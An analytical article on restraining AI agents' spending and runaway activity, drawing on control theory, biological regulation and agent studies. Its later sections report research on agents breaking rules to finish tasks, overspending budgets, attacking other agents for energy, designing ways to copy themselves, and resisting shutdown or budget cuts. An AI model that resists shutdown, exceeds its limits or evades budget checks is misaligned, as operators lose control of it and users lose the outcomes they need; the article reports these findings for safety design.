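Liu and colleagues emphasise that the agent with the countdown matched the accuracy of an agent with a larger budget at 31% lower cost. But when both agents were limited to 10 calls, the one with the countdown spent 31% more than the one without it. Agents without a countdown tended to give up early, using about 14 of 100 available searches. The countdown encouraged the agent to use its budget, which is useful for a hard question but doesn't restrain a runaway agent.

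The countdown also came with advice on how to search at different budget levels, which may have produced some of the gain. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) controls for this kind of effect with a placebo, an extra sentence in the prompt. In its experiments, open models repaired faulty programs under caps of one, two or four attempts. Enforcing a token budget changed how many programs the models repaired. Telling them about the budget, at the start or on every turn, had no more effect than the placebo.

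The two results don't necessarily conflict. An agent with 100 searches has many decisions to make about how to use them, while an agent with two repair attempts has hardly any. The placebo experiment also shows that a cap can severely reduce a weak model's performance. One model repaired 11.1% of programs without a cap but none with a cap, and it used up its budget in all 108 capped runs.

Some agents manage a token budget badly even when exceeding it ends the run. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had to build cheap tools that could do a task in place of a language model. On one task, Claude Opus 5's tools scored 0.713 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the experimenters let the runs that had hit the budget continue, the score rose to 0.929. The agent could build much better tools but had not planned its work to fit the budget. Most of the other agents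 gained less, because their tools had problems that more tokens didn't fix.

Putting a price on tool calls doesn't reliably restrain models either. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) found that most models made fewer calls as the price per call rose, but still systematically went over budget. Two of them often overspent at more than $50 per call.

One reason may be that models misjudge how much work remains. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded five models working on four kinds of task, then replayed each run one turn at a time. At each turn, they asked the same model to estimate a range for the remaining cost or say that the task had become impossible. On all four kinds of task, every model underestimated the remaining cost more often than it overestimated it. When fixing real software faults, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 72% of tasks, but its range contained the true remaining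 cost only 30% of the time.

The models were also late to predict failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still rated success as possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and usually predicted failure only in the last fifth. Training raised a small model's accuracy in judging whether a task was still possible from 25.5% to about 90%. Its predicted ranges for resource use improved less and contained the true figure at most 47% of the time.

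Acting on even a late warning saves tokens. Lin and colleagues calculated that ending a run as soon as the model declared the task impossible would save 28 to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, but would lower the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded. If failed runs use half of an operator's tokens, the total bill would fall by 14 to 32%. AMPK changes what the cell does when energy runs short, and an agent's software can similarly end the run itself instead of leaving the decision to the model.

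## Delay and parallel agents: when a limit acts too late

Software can end a run only after it detects a problem, and detection takes time. Overshoot is the activity that happens between crossing a limit and the stop. It is roughly

overshoot ≈ n × r × d

where n is the number of agents, r is the action rate of each one and d is the delay before the limit acts. Ten agents that each make 6 calls per minute, under a limit that takes 5 minutes to act, make about 300 calls too many. Multiplying by the average cost of a call gives the overshoot in money.

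The accounting agent reportedly spent about $50,000 an hour, or $833 a minute. If a meter had stopped the agent five minutes after it crossed its limit, it would have overspent by about $4,200. A daily report can arrive up to 24 hours late, and by then a loop spending at that rate would have used $1.2 million.

The delay includes every step between the action and the stop. If a meter is five minutes out of date and the operator takes another ten minutes to respond to its alert, the overshoot is $12,500.

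An operator can allow for overshoot by setting the limit lower. With a budget of $10,000 and an expected overshoot of $4,200, the limit should trigger at $5,800. This works only if the agent can't suddenly spend faster than expected, so a rate limit is useful even if it is too loose to stop a loop. Limited to one call per second, the accounting agent could have spent at most about $1,000 in five minutes, plus the cost of a small burst.

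The formula also assumes that the number of agents stays the same during the delay. Suppose instead that spending begins at $1 a minute and doubles every minute because agents keep starting other agents. For a five-minute delay, the formula gives an overshoot of $5, but the actual overshoot is about $45. For a ten-minute delay, the actual overshoot is nearly $1,500.

### Correcting on old data

A throttle, which raises and lowers an agent's rate instead of stopping it, has a further problem with delay. It can go on correcting an error that has already disappeared. The simplest equation for this is

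x′(t) = −k x(t − τ)

Here x is how far the rate is above or below its target, x′ is how fast that difference changes, k is the strength of the correction and τ is the age of the data. The outcome depends only on k multiplied by τ:

| kτ | What happens to the rate |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.37 | It returns smoothly to the target |
| Between 0.37 and 1.57 | It swings past the target, but each swing is smaller than the last |
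| Above 1.57 | Each swing is larger than the last |

*Stability conditions for scalar delay differential equations with a nondelay term* (2016) gives the upper threshold, π/2, as the exact limit of stability. At that limit, the equation has a wave solution that neither grows nor shrinks, x = cos(ωt). This wave satisfies the equation only if the delay is a quarter of a cycle (ωτ = π/2) and ω = k, which together give kτ = π/2. A full cycle at the threshold therefore takes four times the delay, which is a useful clue to the cause of an unexplained rhythm in an agent's activity.

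The lower threshold is kτ = 1/e. A smooth return has the form x = e^(−st), which requires kτ = sτ × e^(−sτ), and the right-hand side peaks at 1/e when s = 1/τ. That value of s is also the fastest rate of decline this kind of throttle can sustain at any strength. With ten-minute-old data, the error can therefore shrink by at most about 63% every ten minutes.

Now suppose that a fleet of agents has been making 1,100 calls per minute and its target is 1,000. A throttle corrects 20% of the error per minute, which sounds gentle, but its data are ten minutes old. Then kτ is 0.2 × 10 = 2, and the equation gives these turning points:

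| Minutes after the throttle starts | Calls per minute |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,100 |
| 5 | 1,000 (on target) |
| 15 | 850 |
| 34 | 1,208 |
| 53 | 713 |

The fleet reaches its target after five minutes, but the data still show 1,100, so the throttle keeps cutting for another ten minutes. The same delay then causes it to raise activity past the target.

The swings can't grow forever, because a rate can't fall below zero and usually has an upper limit. *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds the same π/2 threshold in a model of adaptive agents, and shows that just beyond it the system settles into a repeating cycle. *Stability and Hopf Bifurcation Analysis of the Delay Logistic Equation* (2012) finds the same threshold in a model of a population growing towards a ceiling. Agents that multiply until they reach a cap are in a similar situation if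 the software counts them late.

Smaller corrections or fresher data can fix the throttle. With ten-minute-old data, the fleet eventually settles if the correction is below 15.7% per minute, and settles smoothly if it is at most 3.7%. With the 20% correction, the fleet settles only if the data are less than 7.9 minutes old, and settles smoothly only if they are at most 1.8 minutes old.

A third option is to keep track of corrections the data don't show yet. If the throttle has cut 100 calls per minute since the latest reading, it can subtract them from that reading before calculating any further cut. Software can track spending the same way by adding up the list prices of its own calls, then correcting the total when the provider's bill arrives. This fails if the agent also spends through a route the software doesn't count.

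### Breathing that starts and stops

Delayed correction also occurs in the body. In Cheyne–Stokes breathing, which is common in people with heart failure, breaths grow deeper, then shallower, then stop for a while before the cycle repeats.

Breathing removes carbon dioxide from the blood, and the body adjusts breathing to the level that sensors in the brainstem and neck detect. Blood takes time to travel from the lungs to these sensors. When a failing heart pumps blood more slowly, the sensors detect the effect of each breath later, so the person keeps breathing hard after the lungs have cleared the excess carbon dioxide. The level then falls so far that breathing pauses, and carbon dioxide builds up again before the sensors detect the change.

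*Stability and Hopf bifurcation analysis of a two state delay differential equation* (2022) models human breathing with a single delay. With the other settings fixed at one set of values, breathing stayed steady until the delay reached about 30.8 of the model's time units, and oscillated beyond that. In an older model by Michael Mackey and Leon Glass, a steeper response to carbon dioxide can also start the oscillation, as a larger k can in the throttle.

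In such a patient, the lungs and the sensors may each work normally. Similarly, an agent's meter and throttle could each pass separate tests, and the fault would appear only when a developer ran them together with realistic delays.

### Slow regulation and fast instability in the brain

Some of the body's regulators take days to correct a disturbance. In *Firing Rate Homeostasis in Visual Cortex of Freely Behaving Rodents*, Hengen, Lambo and colleagues (2013) closed one eye of young rats and recorded neurons in the part of the visual cortex that receives input from that eye. The neurons fired less over the first two days, then returned to their earlier rate over the next two or three, although the eye was still closed.

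Torrado Pacheco, Bottorff and Turrigiano (2019), in *Sleep promotes downward firing rate homeostasis*, repeated this and then reopened the eye. On the second day after reopening, firing was on average 114% above baseline. By the fourth day, it was 2% above. The neurons had very different baselines, and the data best fit a pattern in which each neuron returned close to its own. Firing decreased only while the rats slept.

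A drug that blocks one form of learning prevented the surge when the rats received it as the eye reopened. When they received it a day later, after the surge had begun, firing still returned to normal. So the surge came partly from strengthened connections, and a separate process brought the firing back down.

Hebbian plasticity, the usual explanation of how the brain stores memories, strengthens connections between neurons that are active together. The neurons then become more likely to be active together again. This positive feedback can take effect within seconds or minutes, so a regulator that takes days to respond seems far too slow to contain it.

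*Synaptic Plasticity in Neural Networks Needs Homeostasis with a Fast Rate Detector* (Zenke, Hennequin and Gerstner, 2013) tested this in a simulated network of 25,000 neurons. Each neuron kept a moving average of its firing rate and adjusted its learning to bring that average back to a target. The researchers varied how far back the average reached, in steps of one second, and simulated up to 24 hours of activity each time.

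The network remained stable only if the average responded within seconds to minutes. When the response time passed a critical value, the network changed sharply from stable to uncontrolled activity. In a simplified version of the model, a network with a response time just below that value returned to normal after small disturbances but became unstable after larger ones. A limiter on AI agents that has worked for months may likewise be close to failing if no large disturbance has tested it.

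In *Hebbian plasticity requires compensatory processes on multiple timescales*, Zenke and Gerstner (2017) conclude that the slow regulation seen in experiments cannot by itself stop Hebbian runaway. They think that the brain must also have faster compensating processes, and that the slow ones fine-tune its circuits. They accept that published values for the critical time could be wrong by a factor of 5 or 10, but think a factor of 100 is unlikely.

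The argument depends on models, and *Dendrites help mitigate the plasticity-stability dilemma* questions one of their assumptions. Models that need fast regulation typically let connections change all the time, whereas the brain closely controls when they can change. If runaway can build up only at certain moments, a slower regulator may be enough. For the same reason, an agent that may start sub-agents only after an approved planning step is easier to contain.

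A regulator can also act too fast. Zenke and Gerstner point out that neurons carry information by departing from their average rate. If a regulator with a timescale of two seconds pulled each neuron back to one set point, it would let through signals lasting half a second but suppress any lasting more than about five seconds. It could even erase memories. Zenke and Gerstner propose that the fast processes instead act only when activity leaves an allowed range.

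This seems a good rule for agents too. A fast limiter that held every agent to 20 calls per minute would interfere with bursts of useful work. One that acted only above 200 calls per minute would allow ordinary variation, and a slower process could manage the average rate.

### Fast and slow layers

The body controls blood pressure with regulators that act at different speeds. When a person stands up, blood pools in the legs and the pressure in the upper body drops. Within seconds, pressure sensors in the arteries trigger a reflex that speeds up the heart and narrows blood vessels. Hormones that narrow the vessels further take minutes to reach their full effect. The kidneys change blood volume over hours and days by adjusting the body's salt and water.

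The body needs both the reflex and the kidneys to regulate blood pressure. The kidneys respond too slowly to prevent a faint, and the reflex is unreliable over the long term because its sensors adjust to whatever pressure persists.

The same arrangement for agents could look like this, using the accounting agent's $50,000 an hour. The response times are only examples.

| Layer | When it acts | What it decides | Possible overshoot |
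|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Before each call | Whether the budget covers this call | None, if it reserves the full cost |
| Circuit breaker | Within 30 seconds | Whether failures or spending are abnormal | About $420 |
| Person on call | Within 15 minutes | Whether the agent may resume | $12,500 |
| Daily review | Within a day | Whether the limits and targets are right | Up to $1.2 million |

Human review is too slow to be the only defence against a fast loop, and requiring a person to approve every call would slow the agent to that person's pace. But a gateway can't assess whether a task is worth its budget. The fast layers should therefore have simple rules and wide limits, and people should handle the decisions that need judgement.

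The layers also need to pass information upward. If a breaker trips and recovers 40 times overnight, the bill may stay low, and a reviewer who sees only the bill will think nothing is wrong. The daily report should include the number of trips, because frequent trips suggest that the underlying problem remains.

Khan also recommends several layers but sorts them by where they run. Some errors can be caught before the program starts, software can track spending during the run, and a payment service can refuse requests once the agent's wallet is empty. Spreading the checks out helps if they fail for different reasons, but a breaker and an alert that rely on the same delayed bill will both be late.

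### Parallel agents and a shared budget

Fan-out raises n in the overshoot formula. It can also cause a limiter to fail even if it works perfectly for one agent. In Khan's test of parallel agents, three sub-agents shared a budget of 60 units, each unit worth a thousandth of a cent. Each sub-agent made one call costing 23 units, for a total of 69.

In the careless version, each sub-agent checked the balance, made its call and then recorded its usage. While the first waited for the model's response, the other two checked the same balance. It still showed 60 units, so all three made their calls and used a total of 69. Programmers call this a race, because the outcome depends on which step happens first.

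The careful version used a lock, which lets only one sub-agent at a time check and change the balance. Each sub-agent reserved 31 units before its call and returned what it didn't use. Two reservations would have come to 62 units, so only one fitted within the budget. A third version gave each sub-agent its own share of the budget at the start.

| Version | Budget | Calls allowed | Units spent | Runs over budget |
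|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared balance, no lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared balance with a lock | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Separate shares | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Separate shares | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

Khan wrote the faulty code for the test and turned off the randomness in the model's answers, which made the 30 runs nearly identical. The runs therefore show that the race can happen, but not how often it happens in practice.

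Khan also varied the budget, and the careless version overspent only when the budget was below the 69 units that three calls cost. A developer who tests it with a larger budget will therefore miss the problem. The possible overspend grows with the number of agents. If 100 agents as expensive as the accounting agent checked a nearly empty budget at the same time, one round of calls could overspend it by about $330.

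Giving each sub-agent a separate share of the budget avoids the race without a lock but can leave money unused. With a budget of 60 units, each share was 20, too little for a 31-unit reservation, so none of the sub-agents could work. A shared balance with a lock is more flexible. The lock should cover only the check and the reservation, because holding it during the call would make the agents take turns. An ordinary lock works only within one program, so agents on several machines need a shared service that keeps the balance.

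An operator can also limit how many agents run at once. *SPOQ* (Carbowitz and Kumar, 2026) describes a system that sorts coding tasks into waves. Tasks in the same wave don't depend on each other, so agents can work on them in parallel, and the next wave starts when they finish. On artificial task lists with no limit on parallel work, running tasks in waves was up to 14.3 times faster than running them one at a time. With real model calls on a machine that could run two at once, it was 1.4 times faster.

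The two tests used different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure exactly what is lost by limiting agents to two slots, but a tight limit clearly gives up much of the benefit of fan-out. The end of a wave is a convenient time to check the budget, because no calls are running and the balance is up to date. A wave of 100 expensive tasks can still overspend before that check, so the software should reserve the cost of the whole wave in advance.

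### Ants that wait for other ants to return

Harvester ant colonies in the deserts of the American Southwest regulate many parallel workers without a central count. Foragers lose water while they search in the heat, and the colony gets water from the fats in the seeds they bring back. Sending out too many foragers when food is scarce therefore wastes water as well as effort.

*The Regulation of Ant Colony Foraging Activity without Spatial Information* (Prabhakar, Dektar and Gordon, 2012) describes how the colony avoids this. Ants waiting near the entrance touch antennae with foragers returning with seeds, and frequent contact makes the waiting ants more likely to leave. When food is plentiful, foragers return with seeds sooner, so more ants go out.

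The researchers modelled the rate at which ants leave, α, in short time slots:

new α = old α − q × (ants that just left) + c × (ants that just returned) − d

Each returning ant raises the departure rate by c, and each departing ant lowers it by q, because fewer ants are left waiting at the entrance. The rate also falls by d in each time slot, though the simulations set d to zero. It never falls below a small minimum, so a few ants leave even when none return.

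When q is 0.05, as in the simulations, the rate falls by about 5% per slot once returns stop, so it halves in about 14 slots. This doesn't require any ant to notice a problem or send a warning.

To test the model, the researchers ran 62 field trials in which they kept foragers from returning for about three minutes. Fewer ants then left the nest, and the rate recovered with a lag after foragers began returning again. Departures followed returns more closely in the model than in the field, probably because the model leaves out influences such as the shape of the nest. The researchers also chose c separately for each trial, which made a good fit easier.

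They compare the process to computer networks, where the internet protocol TCP works in a similar way. The receiver acknowledges data as it arrives, and each acknowledgement lets the sender send more. If the acknowledgements stop, the sender must soon stop too, apart from occasional attempts to resend.

An agent could work under the same rule. For example, it could be allowed at most ten attempts without a confirmed result, and each confirmed result would allow it one more. This is a token bucket that refills when results are confirmed instead of at a fixed rate. The accounting agent would have stopped after ten failed repairs, at a cost of about $33. If it also had the simulated ants' minimum rate of 0.01 per second, it could have made 36 more attempts an hour, at about $120 an hour. These extra attempts would serve the same purpose as a circuit breaker's trial calls.

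The main advantage of this rule is that the agent stops when it receives no confirmation. A spending alert helps only if it arrives, so a broken meter leaves the agent running. Under this rule, a broken confirmation system stops useful work, which is annoying but costs much less than letting the agent keep spending.

The rule depends on what counts as a result. Harvester ants almost always search until they find a seed, so a returning forager is good evidence of food. An agent's claim that it has finished is weaker evidence that the work is done.

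Allowing another attempt after each success can also let an agent do too much. Each machine the DN42 agent rented started up as requested, and if that had counted as a result, the rule would have allowed it to rent another. Sending out more workers whenever workers succeed is positive feedback, so a colony also needs a way to detect when it has enough. In *Emergent regulation of ant foraging frequency*, Baltiansky, Frankel and colleagues (2023) report that foraging trips become less frequent in direct proportion to how full the colony is. For agents, a confirmed result could allow another attempt only while work remains.

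### Stop signals in honeybees

Honeybees recruit foragers with a separate signal, the waggle dance. A bee that has found good flowers dances to tell other bees where to fly. *Sting, Carry and Stock* notes that dances and scent trails can carry outdated information, and that workers compensate by repeatedly returning to check the food source. A dance could keep sending bees to flowers that have since become dangerous.

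Bees can cut such a dance short with a stop signal. One bee butts the dancer with her head and gives a brief vibrating beep. The biologist James Nieh reported in 2010 that bees attacked at a feeding site gave more of these signals and aimed them at dancers advertising that site. A single signal may not end a dance, but dancers that receive signals tend to stop sooner.

The signal reduces recruitment but doesn't call back bees that are already on their way. A sub-agent that finds its task is impossible or harmful could also signal the parent not to start more like it. This would limit n before any central meter shows unusual spending. But the sub-agents already running would continue, so the software would need a way to cancel them too.

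If such a signal lets any sub-agent halt a whole task, a single confused sub-agent can stop useful work, and so can an attacker who controls a web page that a sub-agent reads. Requiring signals from several sub-agents would help with isolated mistakes. It would help less if they all run on the same model and read the same page, because they may well make the same mistake.

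## Where the comparison with organisms breaks down

A colony of bees that stops advertising a dangerous flower looks like a ready-made design for agents, and so do many of the other mechanisms by which organisms restrain themselves. The case for borrowing them is an argument from analogy: because two things are alike in some respects, they are probably alike in another. Written out, it runs like this:

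1. Organisms face runaway activity.
2. Their mechanisms keep it within bounds.
3. Natural selection has tested these mechanisms thoroughly.
4. Runaway activity in agents is similar in the respects that matter.
5. So the same designs should work for agents.

The first premise is well supported. A wave of electrical spikes can circle in a damaged heart, and connections between neurons that strengthen with use would keep strengthening if nothing opposed them. The other premises need more qualification.

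### What natural selection tested

These mechanisms usually keep activity within bounds, but some of the most common serious diseases are failures of regulation. Epilepsy involves uncontrolled firing of neurons, and cancer is uncontrolled cell division. In long-lasting high blood pressure, the reflex that stabilizes blood pressure may still work normally but keep the pressure too high.

Such failures persist because selection favours traits that leave more descendants, and an illness that strikes at 70 barely affects how many a person has. Selection can even favour a mechanism that kills some of the young. Suppose a limiter fails fatally in one animal in 100 before it breeds, but helps the other 99 raise 5% more offspring. The average number of offspring is then 0.99 × 1.05 ≈ 1.04 times what it would be without the limiter, so the limiter spreads. A company would be unlikely to accept a spending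 limiter that bankrupted one customer in 100 in return for 4% more work.

Natural selection also acted on each mechanism as part of a whole body. The heart's refractory period prevents circulating waves only in combination with the speed at which heart muscle conducts, and in the SWORD trial more patients died on a drug that changed one part of this system than on placebo. A developer who copies one mechanism into an agent copies it without the rest of the system it worked in.

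Defenders of the analogy can reply that some patterns are too widespread to depend on one environment. Plants, single cells and animals all habituate through quite different mechanisms, which suggests that weakening a response to harmless repetition is useful in many settings. This supports the general pattern but not the details. For example, the 200 milliseconds for which heart muscle cannot fire don't help us decide how long an agent should wait between purchases.

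### A shared form is not a shared problem

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* is the most careful attempt to explain how cells and agents are alike. It describes a gene and an agent's capability in the same mathematical terms. Each has an internal state, an output that depends on that state, and a rule for updating the state when an input arrives. For a gene, the output is a protein and the inputs are the molecules that regulate it. For an agent, the output is a message or tool call and the inputs are what it observes.

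Homeostatic regulation and limits on AI agents do share a form, but a vending machine has it too. Its state is the money inserted so far, its output is a drink or nothing, and each coin updates the state. Banu, who drew the comparison, accepts this limitation and does not claim that the two domains agree in their mechanisms, their timing or the distribution of their failures. Inferring that a limiter will transfer from one domain to the other requires agreement on at least some of these.

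One difference that seems especially important to how failures arise is that an animal has several needs but only one body. A squirrel that cannot open a nut gets hungrier, colder or more exposed to hawks while it tries, and eventually another need makes it stop. An agent in a retry loop has no second need that grows while it retries. If the operator has other work, they can start another agent for it while the first keeps retrying.

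### When one action does the damage

Most of the mechanisms compared so far restrain how often something happens. The harm an agent does depends on two quantities:

expected harm per hour = actions per hour × average harm per action

A rate limit reduces only the harm that builds up over many calls, such as the $10 spent on a thousand web searches at a cent each. A limit of one call per hour would still let an agent delete the only copy of a customer database, because that takes one call.

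*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated organisations on tasks the agents could finish only by breaking a rule. One agent revoked a security certificate without the required approval, and all nine services that used the certificate failed. When the software prompted agents to keep going until they finished, the median run had 41 tool calls, so no sensible limit on the number of calls would have prevented the revocation.

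Counting actions works better for bodies than for agents because a body's repeated actions are fairly uniform in size. One heartbeat moves about as much blood as the next, and the size of the mouth limits each mouthful. An agent can delete one file or a million with a single command.

The best reply is that cells do have safeguards against steps that should not happen by accident. *Biological Motifs* describes the coherent feed-forward loop, in which a signal reaches a gene both directly and through a slower intermediate. In one form, the gene switches on only when the signal arrives by both routes, so a brief pulse has no effect. Banu sees the same structure in software that requires a second, independent approval before a risky action.

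How much the second check helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. If each wrongly approves an action with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both are wrong is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each check fails 10% of the time, two independent checks both fail 1% of the time. If their failures have a correlation of 0.5, both fail 5.5% of the time, and at 0.9 both fail 9.1% of the time, which is hardly better than a single check. Two copies of one model reading the same web page could easily have a correlation near 0.9.

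This is a sound rule for destructive actions, but people can arrive at it without studying genes. Companies, for example, have long required two signatures on large payments.

### Agents have no normal rate

An adult's heart beats about 60 times a minute at rest and perhaps 180 times in hard exercise. The useful range is about threefold, so a rate of 400 is clearly a fault, and evolution can build the limits into the tissue.

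Agents have no such range of useful rates. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had produced a proof solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. That is about 880,000 agent-hours, or a century of continuous work by one agent. If each agent made only one call per minute, the group made 600,000 calls per hour, 40 times as many as the accounting agent made while repeating a useless repair.

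Each neuron in the visual cortex has its own baseline firing rate, and an agent's limit could likewise be based on its own past activity. However, a neuron's function stays much the same for life, whereas an agent's task changes with every prompt. An agent that answered five questions yesterday may have to check 50,000 invoices today, and yesterday's rate would not help determine the right rate for that work. A limit tied to the task, such as three calls per invoice, would work better.

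### Limits that protect someone else

An organism's limits are part of its body and mostly protect it. A neuron can't postpone its refractory period, and an animal that kept eating long after it was full would harm itself.

Developers add an agent's limits from outside, and these mostly protect other people's interests, such as the owner's money, the provider's capacity, and the customers' data. Going over budget doesn't damage the agent. Describing a limit in the prompt doesn't make it part of the agent either. In *BioBlue*, small models ran far past targets they had been given.

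Training can make this worse. Suppose an agent finishes 60% of its tasks if it stays within a limit and 80% if it goes past. Training that gives one point per finished task, and nothing for restraint, will favour going past. A penalty F for each violation removes the advantage only if

q × F > 0.2

where q is the chance that the developers detect the violation. If they detect half of all violations, any penalty above 0.4 is enough. If they detect 2%, it has to exceed 10, and whatever training remains effective will favour the kinds of violation they miss.

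Lee and colleagues tested 12 open models and found that urging agents to finish raised the share of runs that broke a documented rule from 32.2% to 43.6%. However, the agents' persistence came from prompts, not from training.

Many biologists would object that a body is the wrong comparison. Plenty of biological limits, including those on cell division, restrain one part for the benefit of the whole and work well for decades. This makes the cases where the limits on cell division fail worth a closer look.

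### Cancer

When a skin cell stops dividing, the body benefits but the cell's line of descent ends. A mutated cell that keeps dividing leaves more descendants, at least while the body lives. Selection among the cells within a body therefore favours those that escape limits on division, even though selection among bodies favours keeping those limits. The evolutionary interests of the body, which imposes the limits, conflict with those of the cell.

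Relative to the company that runs it, an agent is more like a cell in a body than like a whole animal. Agents spread when operators copy what works, rather than by mutating and breeding on their own. Suppose 1% of a company's agent configurations get around their budgets and finish twice as many tasks as the rest. If the company allocates next month's copies in proportion to tasks finished, the ratio of these agents to the rest starts at 1 to 99 and doubles every month. After seven months it is 128 to 99, so 56% of the agents get around their budgets, though nobody chose that outcome. The company could avoid this by giving no credit for tasks finished over budget.

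The body has several safeguards against cancer. Telomeres limit the number of times a cell can divide, badly damaged cells destroy themselves, and immune cells kill some of those that don't. In 1954 the statistician Peter Armitage and the epidemiologist Richard Doll noted that death rates from many cancers rise with roughly the sixth power of age, so doubling the age multiplies the rate by 2⁶ = 64. One would expect this if a cell became cancerous only after about seven rare changes, each as likely in one year as in the next. The chance that six have already happened grows with the sixth power of age, and the seventh then starts the disease.

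Several layers of limits can delay an agent's escape in the same way, unless one leaked password defeats them all.

The comparison favours agents in one respect. A body can kill healthy cells by mistake without much harm because it has trillions and can replace most of them. An operator who regularly saves an agent's work can also stop an agent that behaves suspiciously and restart it with little loss, so the threshold for stopping it can be low.

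### Giving an agent something to lose

If imposed limits are weak because the agent has no stake in them, one remedy is to give it a stake. Candia-Rivera argues that today's systems lack any "genuine concern" because designers impose objectives on them, and proposes penalising an agent for letting its internal variables leave their preferred ranges.

Internal variables such as available energy would also affect how the agent chooses. In one common rule, the probability of an action with expected value Q is proportional to e^(Q/τ), where τ sets how random the choice is. If two actions have expected values of 2 and 1, the agent picks the better one 73% of the time when τ is 1, 88% when τ is 0.5 and 62% when τ is 2. Candia-Rivera notes that a shortage could raise or lower τ, since in biological models some animals become cautious when resources run low and others take more risks to find food.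 A developer who gives an agent an internal energy variable would therefore have to find out whether a shortage makes it more cautious or more willing to take risks.

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed language model agents on a simulated grid to see how they behave as energy runs out. Every step used energy, and an agent with none left died. The researchers listed the possible actions in the prompt, including sharing energy and killing another agent for its energy, but did not tell the agents to survive.

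In the harshest test, two agents were placed next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. When the prompt added that the agent was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%.

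Masumori and Ikegami take this fall as a sign that the original attacks reflected genuine survival instincts. It could equally mean that the model was acting out whatever story the prompt suggested. Every reported rate is also a multiple of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per model. In that case, GPT-4o's attacks would have fallen from five to one, and a difference at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

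In another test, the agents had to fetch treasure. When the path crossed lethal poison, four models obeyed in only 33.3% of trials, three obeyed every time and one obeyed in 83.3%. GPT-4o mini was among the four, but its rate was only 50% even on a safe path. Refusing to cross the poison may also be a reasonable reading of the task, since a dead agent might never reach the treasure. All eight models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

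*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) ran six agents on the open internet, rather than in a simulation, for about twelve weeks with no assigned task. Every model call reduced an agent's budget, and an empty budget counted as death. The agents could write, publish, trade and talk to each other and to people.

Early on, the software woke one agent every five minutes, and the agent spent most of its daily budget waking up and going back to sleep. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it themselves. Having a stake should encourage this kind of restraint, but the researchers made the first correction.

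The agents never supported themselves. They began with a fixed balance of $600, and none earned enough to continue, so from 9 May the researchers paid a basic income of $15 a day. The first money an agent earned for itself was $5, from a stranger who bought a book of its essays. On the allowance, the agents sent fewer messages but still started a high share of them unprompted. Conversations between agents could still turn into self-reinforcing loops, even when money was scarce.

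For their experiment, Masumori and colleagues removed a default instruction that told agents "do not pursue self-preservation, replication, resource acquisition, or power-seeking". Activity that the agents started themselves rose steeply afterwards, though other changes happened around the same time. The agents also designed a scheme for moving an encrypted copy of an agent elsewhere once the others agreed that its host had died. The researchers saw no harmful escalation, seizing of resources or attempt to escape containment. They add that this does not guarantee safety, because people monitored the agents and could halt any of them.

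Most operators would lose more than they gain by giving an agent a stake in its own survival. They want the agent to stop when the money runs out, and that stake would give it a reason to find more.

Larger tests with recent models suggest that the reason to resist can be strong. In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models decisions about themselves, such as whether to accept a shutdown or hand their work to a replacement. The agents resisted or stalled in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes, and in 70% of those cases the user did not get the outcome they needed. Rates ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across all models, the rate was highest, at 69%, when the decision was whether to give up access or computing power, which is much like accepting a budget cut.

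Zhang and colleagues also found that the agent blocked the outcome in 24% of episodes when it faced permanent deletion, but in 12% when it faced restriction. Designers should therefore pause an agent that runs out of budget and keep its memory, instead of deleting the agent as OpenLife does.

Some of the resistance had reasons other than protecting the agent itself. A coding agent that had to uninstall itself and erase its memory resisted in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when the memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes, a problem that a backup would solve. Zhang and colleagues also count an agent as resisting if it hands the decision back to the person who delegated it. Claude Haiku 5.5 did this often, and it is sometimes sensible.

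Earlier studies have found different effects of threats on agents' behavior. In *Survive at All Costs* (2026), an agent managing a company's financial files faced dismissal if the company kept losing money, and most models considered risky ways to avoid dismissal. Zhang and colleagues cite another study in which a notice of permanent termination had no clear effect on how often agents took a forbidden shortcut.

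### Whether engineers needed the biology

Even a design that survives all these objections may be one that engineers already had. Telephone networks kept some lines free for priority calls long before anyone wrote an agent, and control theory covers feedback, delay and overshoot more precisely than physiology does. Physiologists took the vocabulary of set points from control engineers, so a developer who borrows it from physiology may only be returning it to engineering.

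Settling this requires testing a biological design against a simple alternative. *Do Biological Structural Guarantees Earn Their Complexity?* (Banu, 2026) did this for three designs, with 1,000 simulated trials per scenario for each of ten random starting points. The main comparisons used no language models.

| Situation | Measure | Biological design | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursts of heavy demand | Critical operations served while the budget is low | 100% | 39.8% |
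| Gradually rising costs | Critical operations served while the budget is low | 100% | 76.9% |
| Constant demand, one sudden spike, or mixed priorities | All operations completed | 100% | 100% |
| Four of ten agents compromised | Time steps with a correct alarm | 71.1% | 5.2% |
| Exact loops | Steps judged correctly | 57.1% | 94.0% |
| An agent settling on an answer | Steps judged correctly | 96.0% | 40.1% |

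The budget test used a design based on AMPK, the enzyme that cuts a cell's energy use when ATP runs short. When the budget falls below 10%, the software rejects any operation with a priority under 5. The baseline was a plain counter that serves requests in order until the budget runs out.

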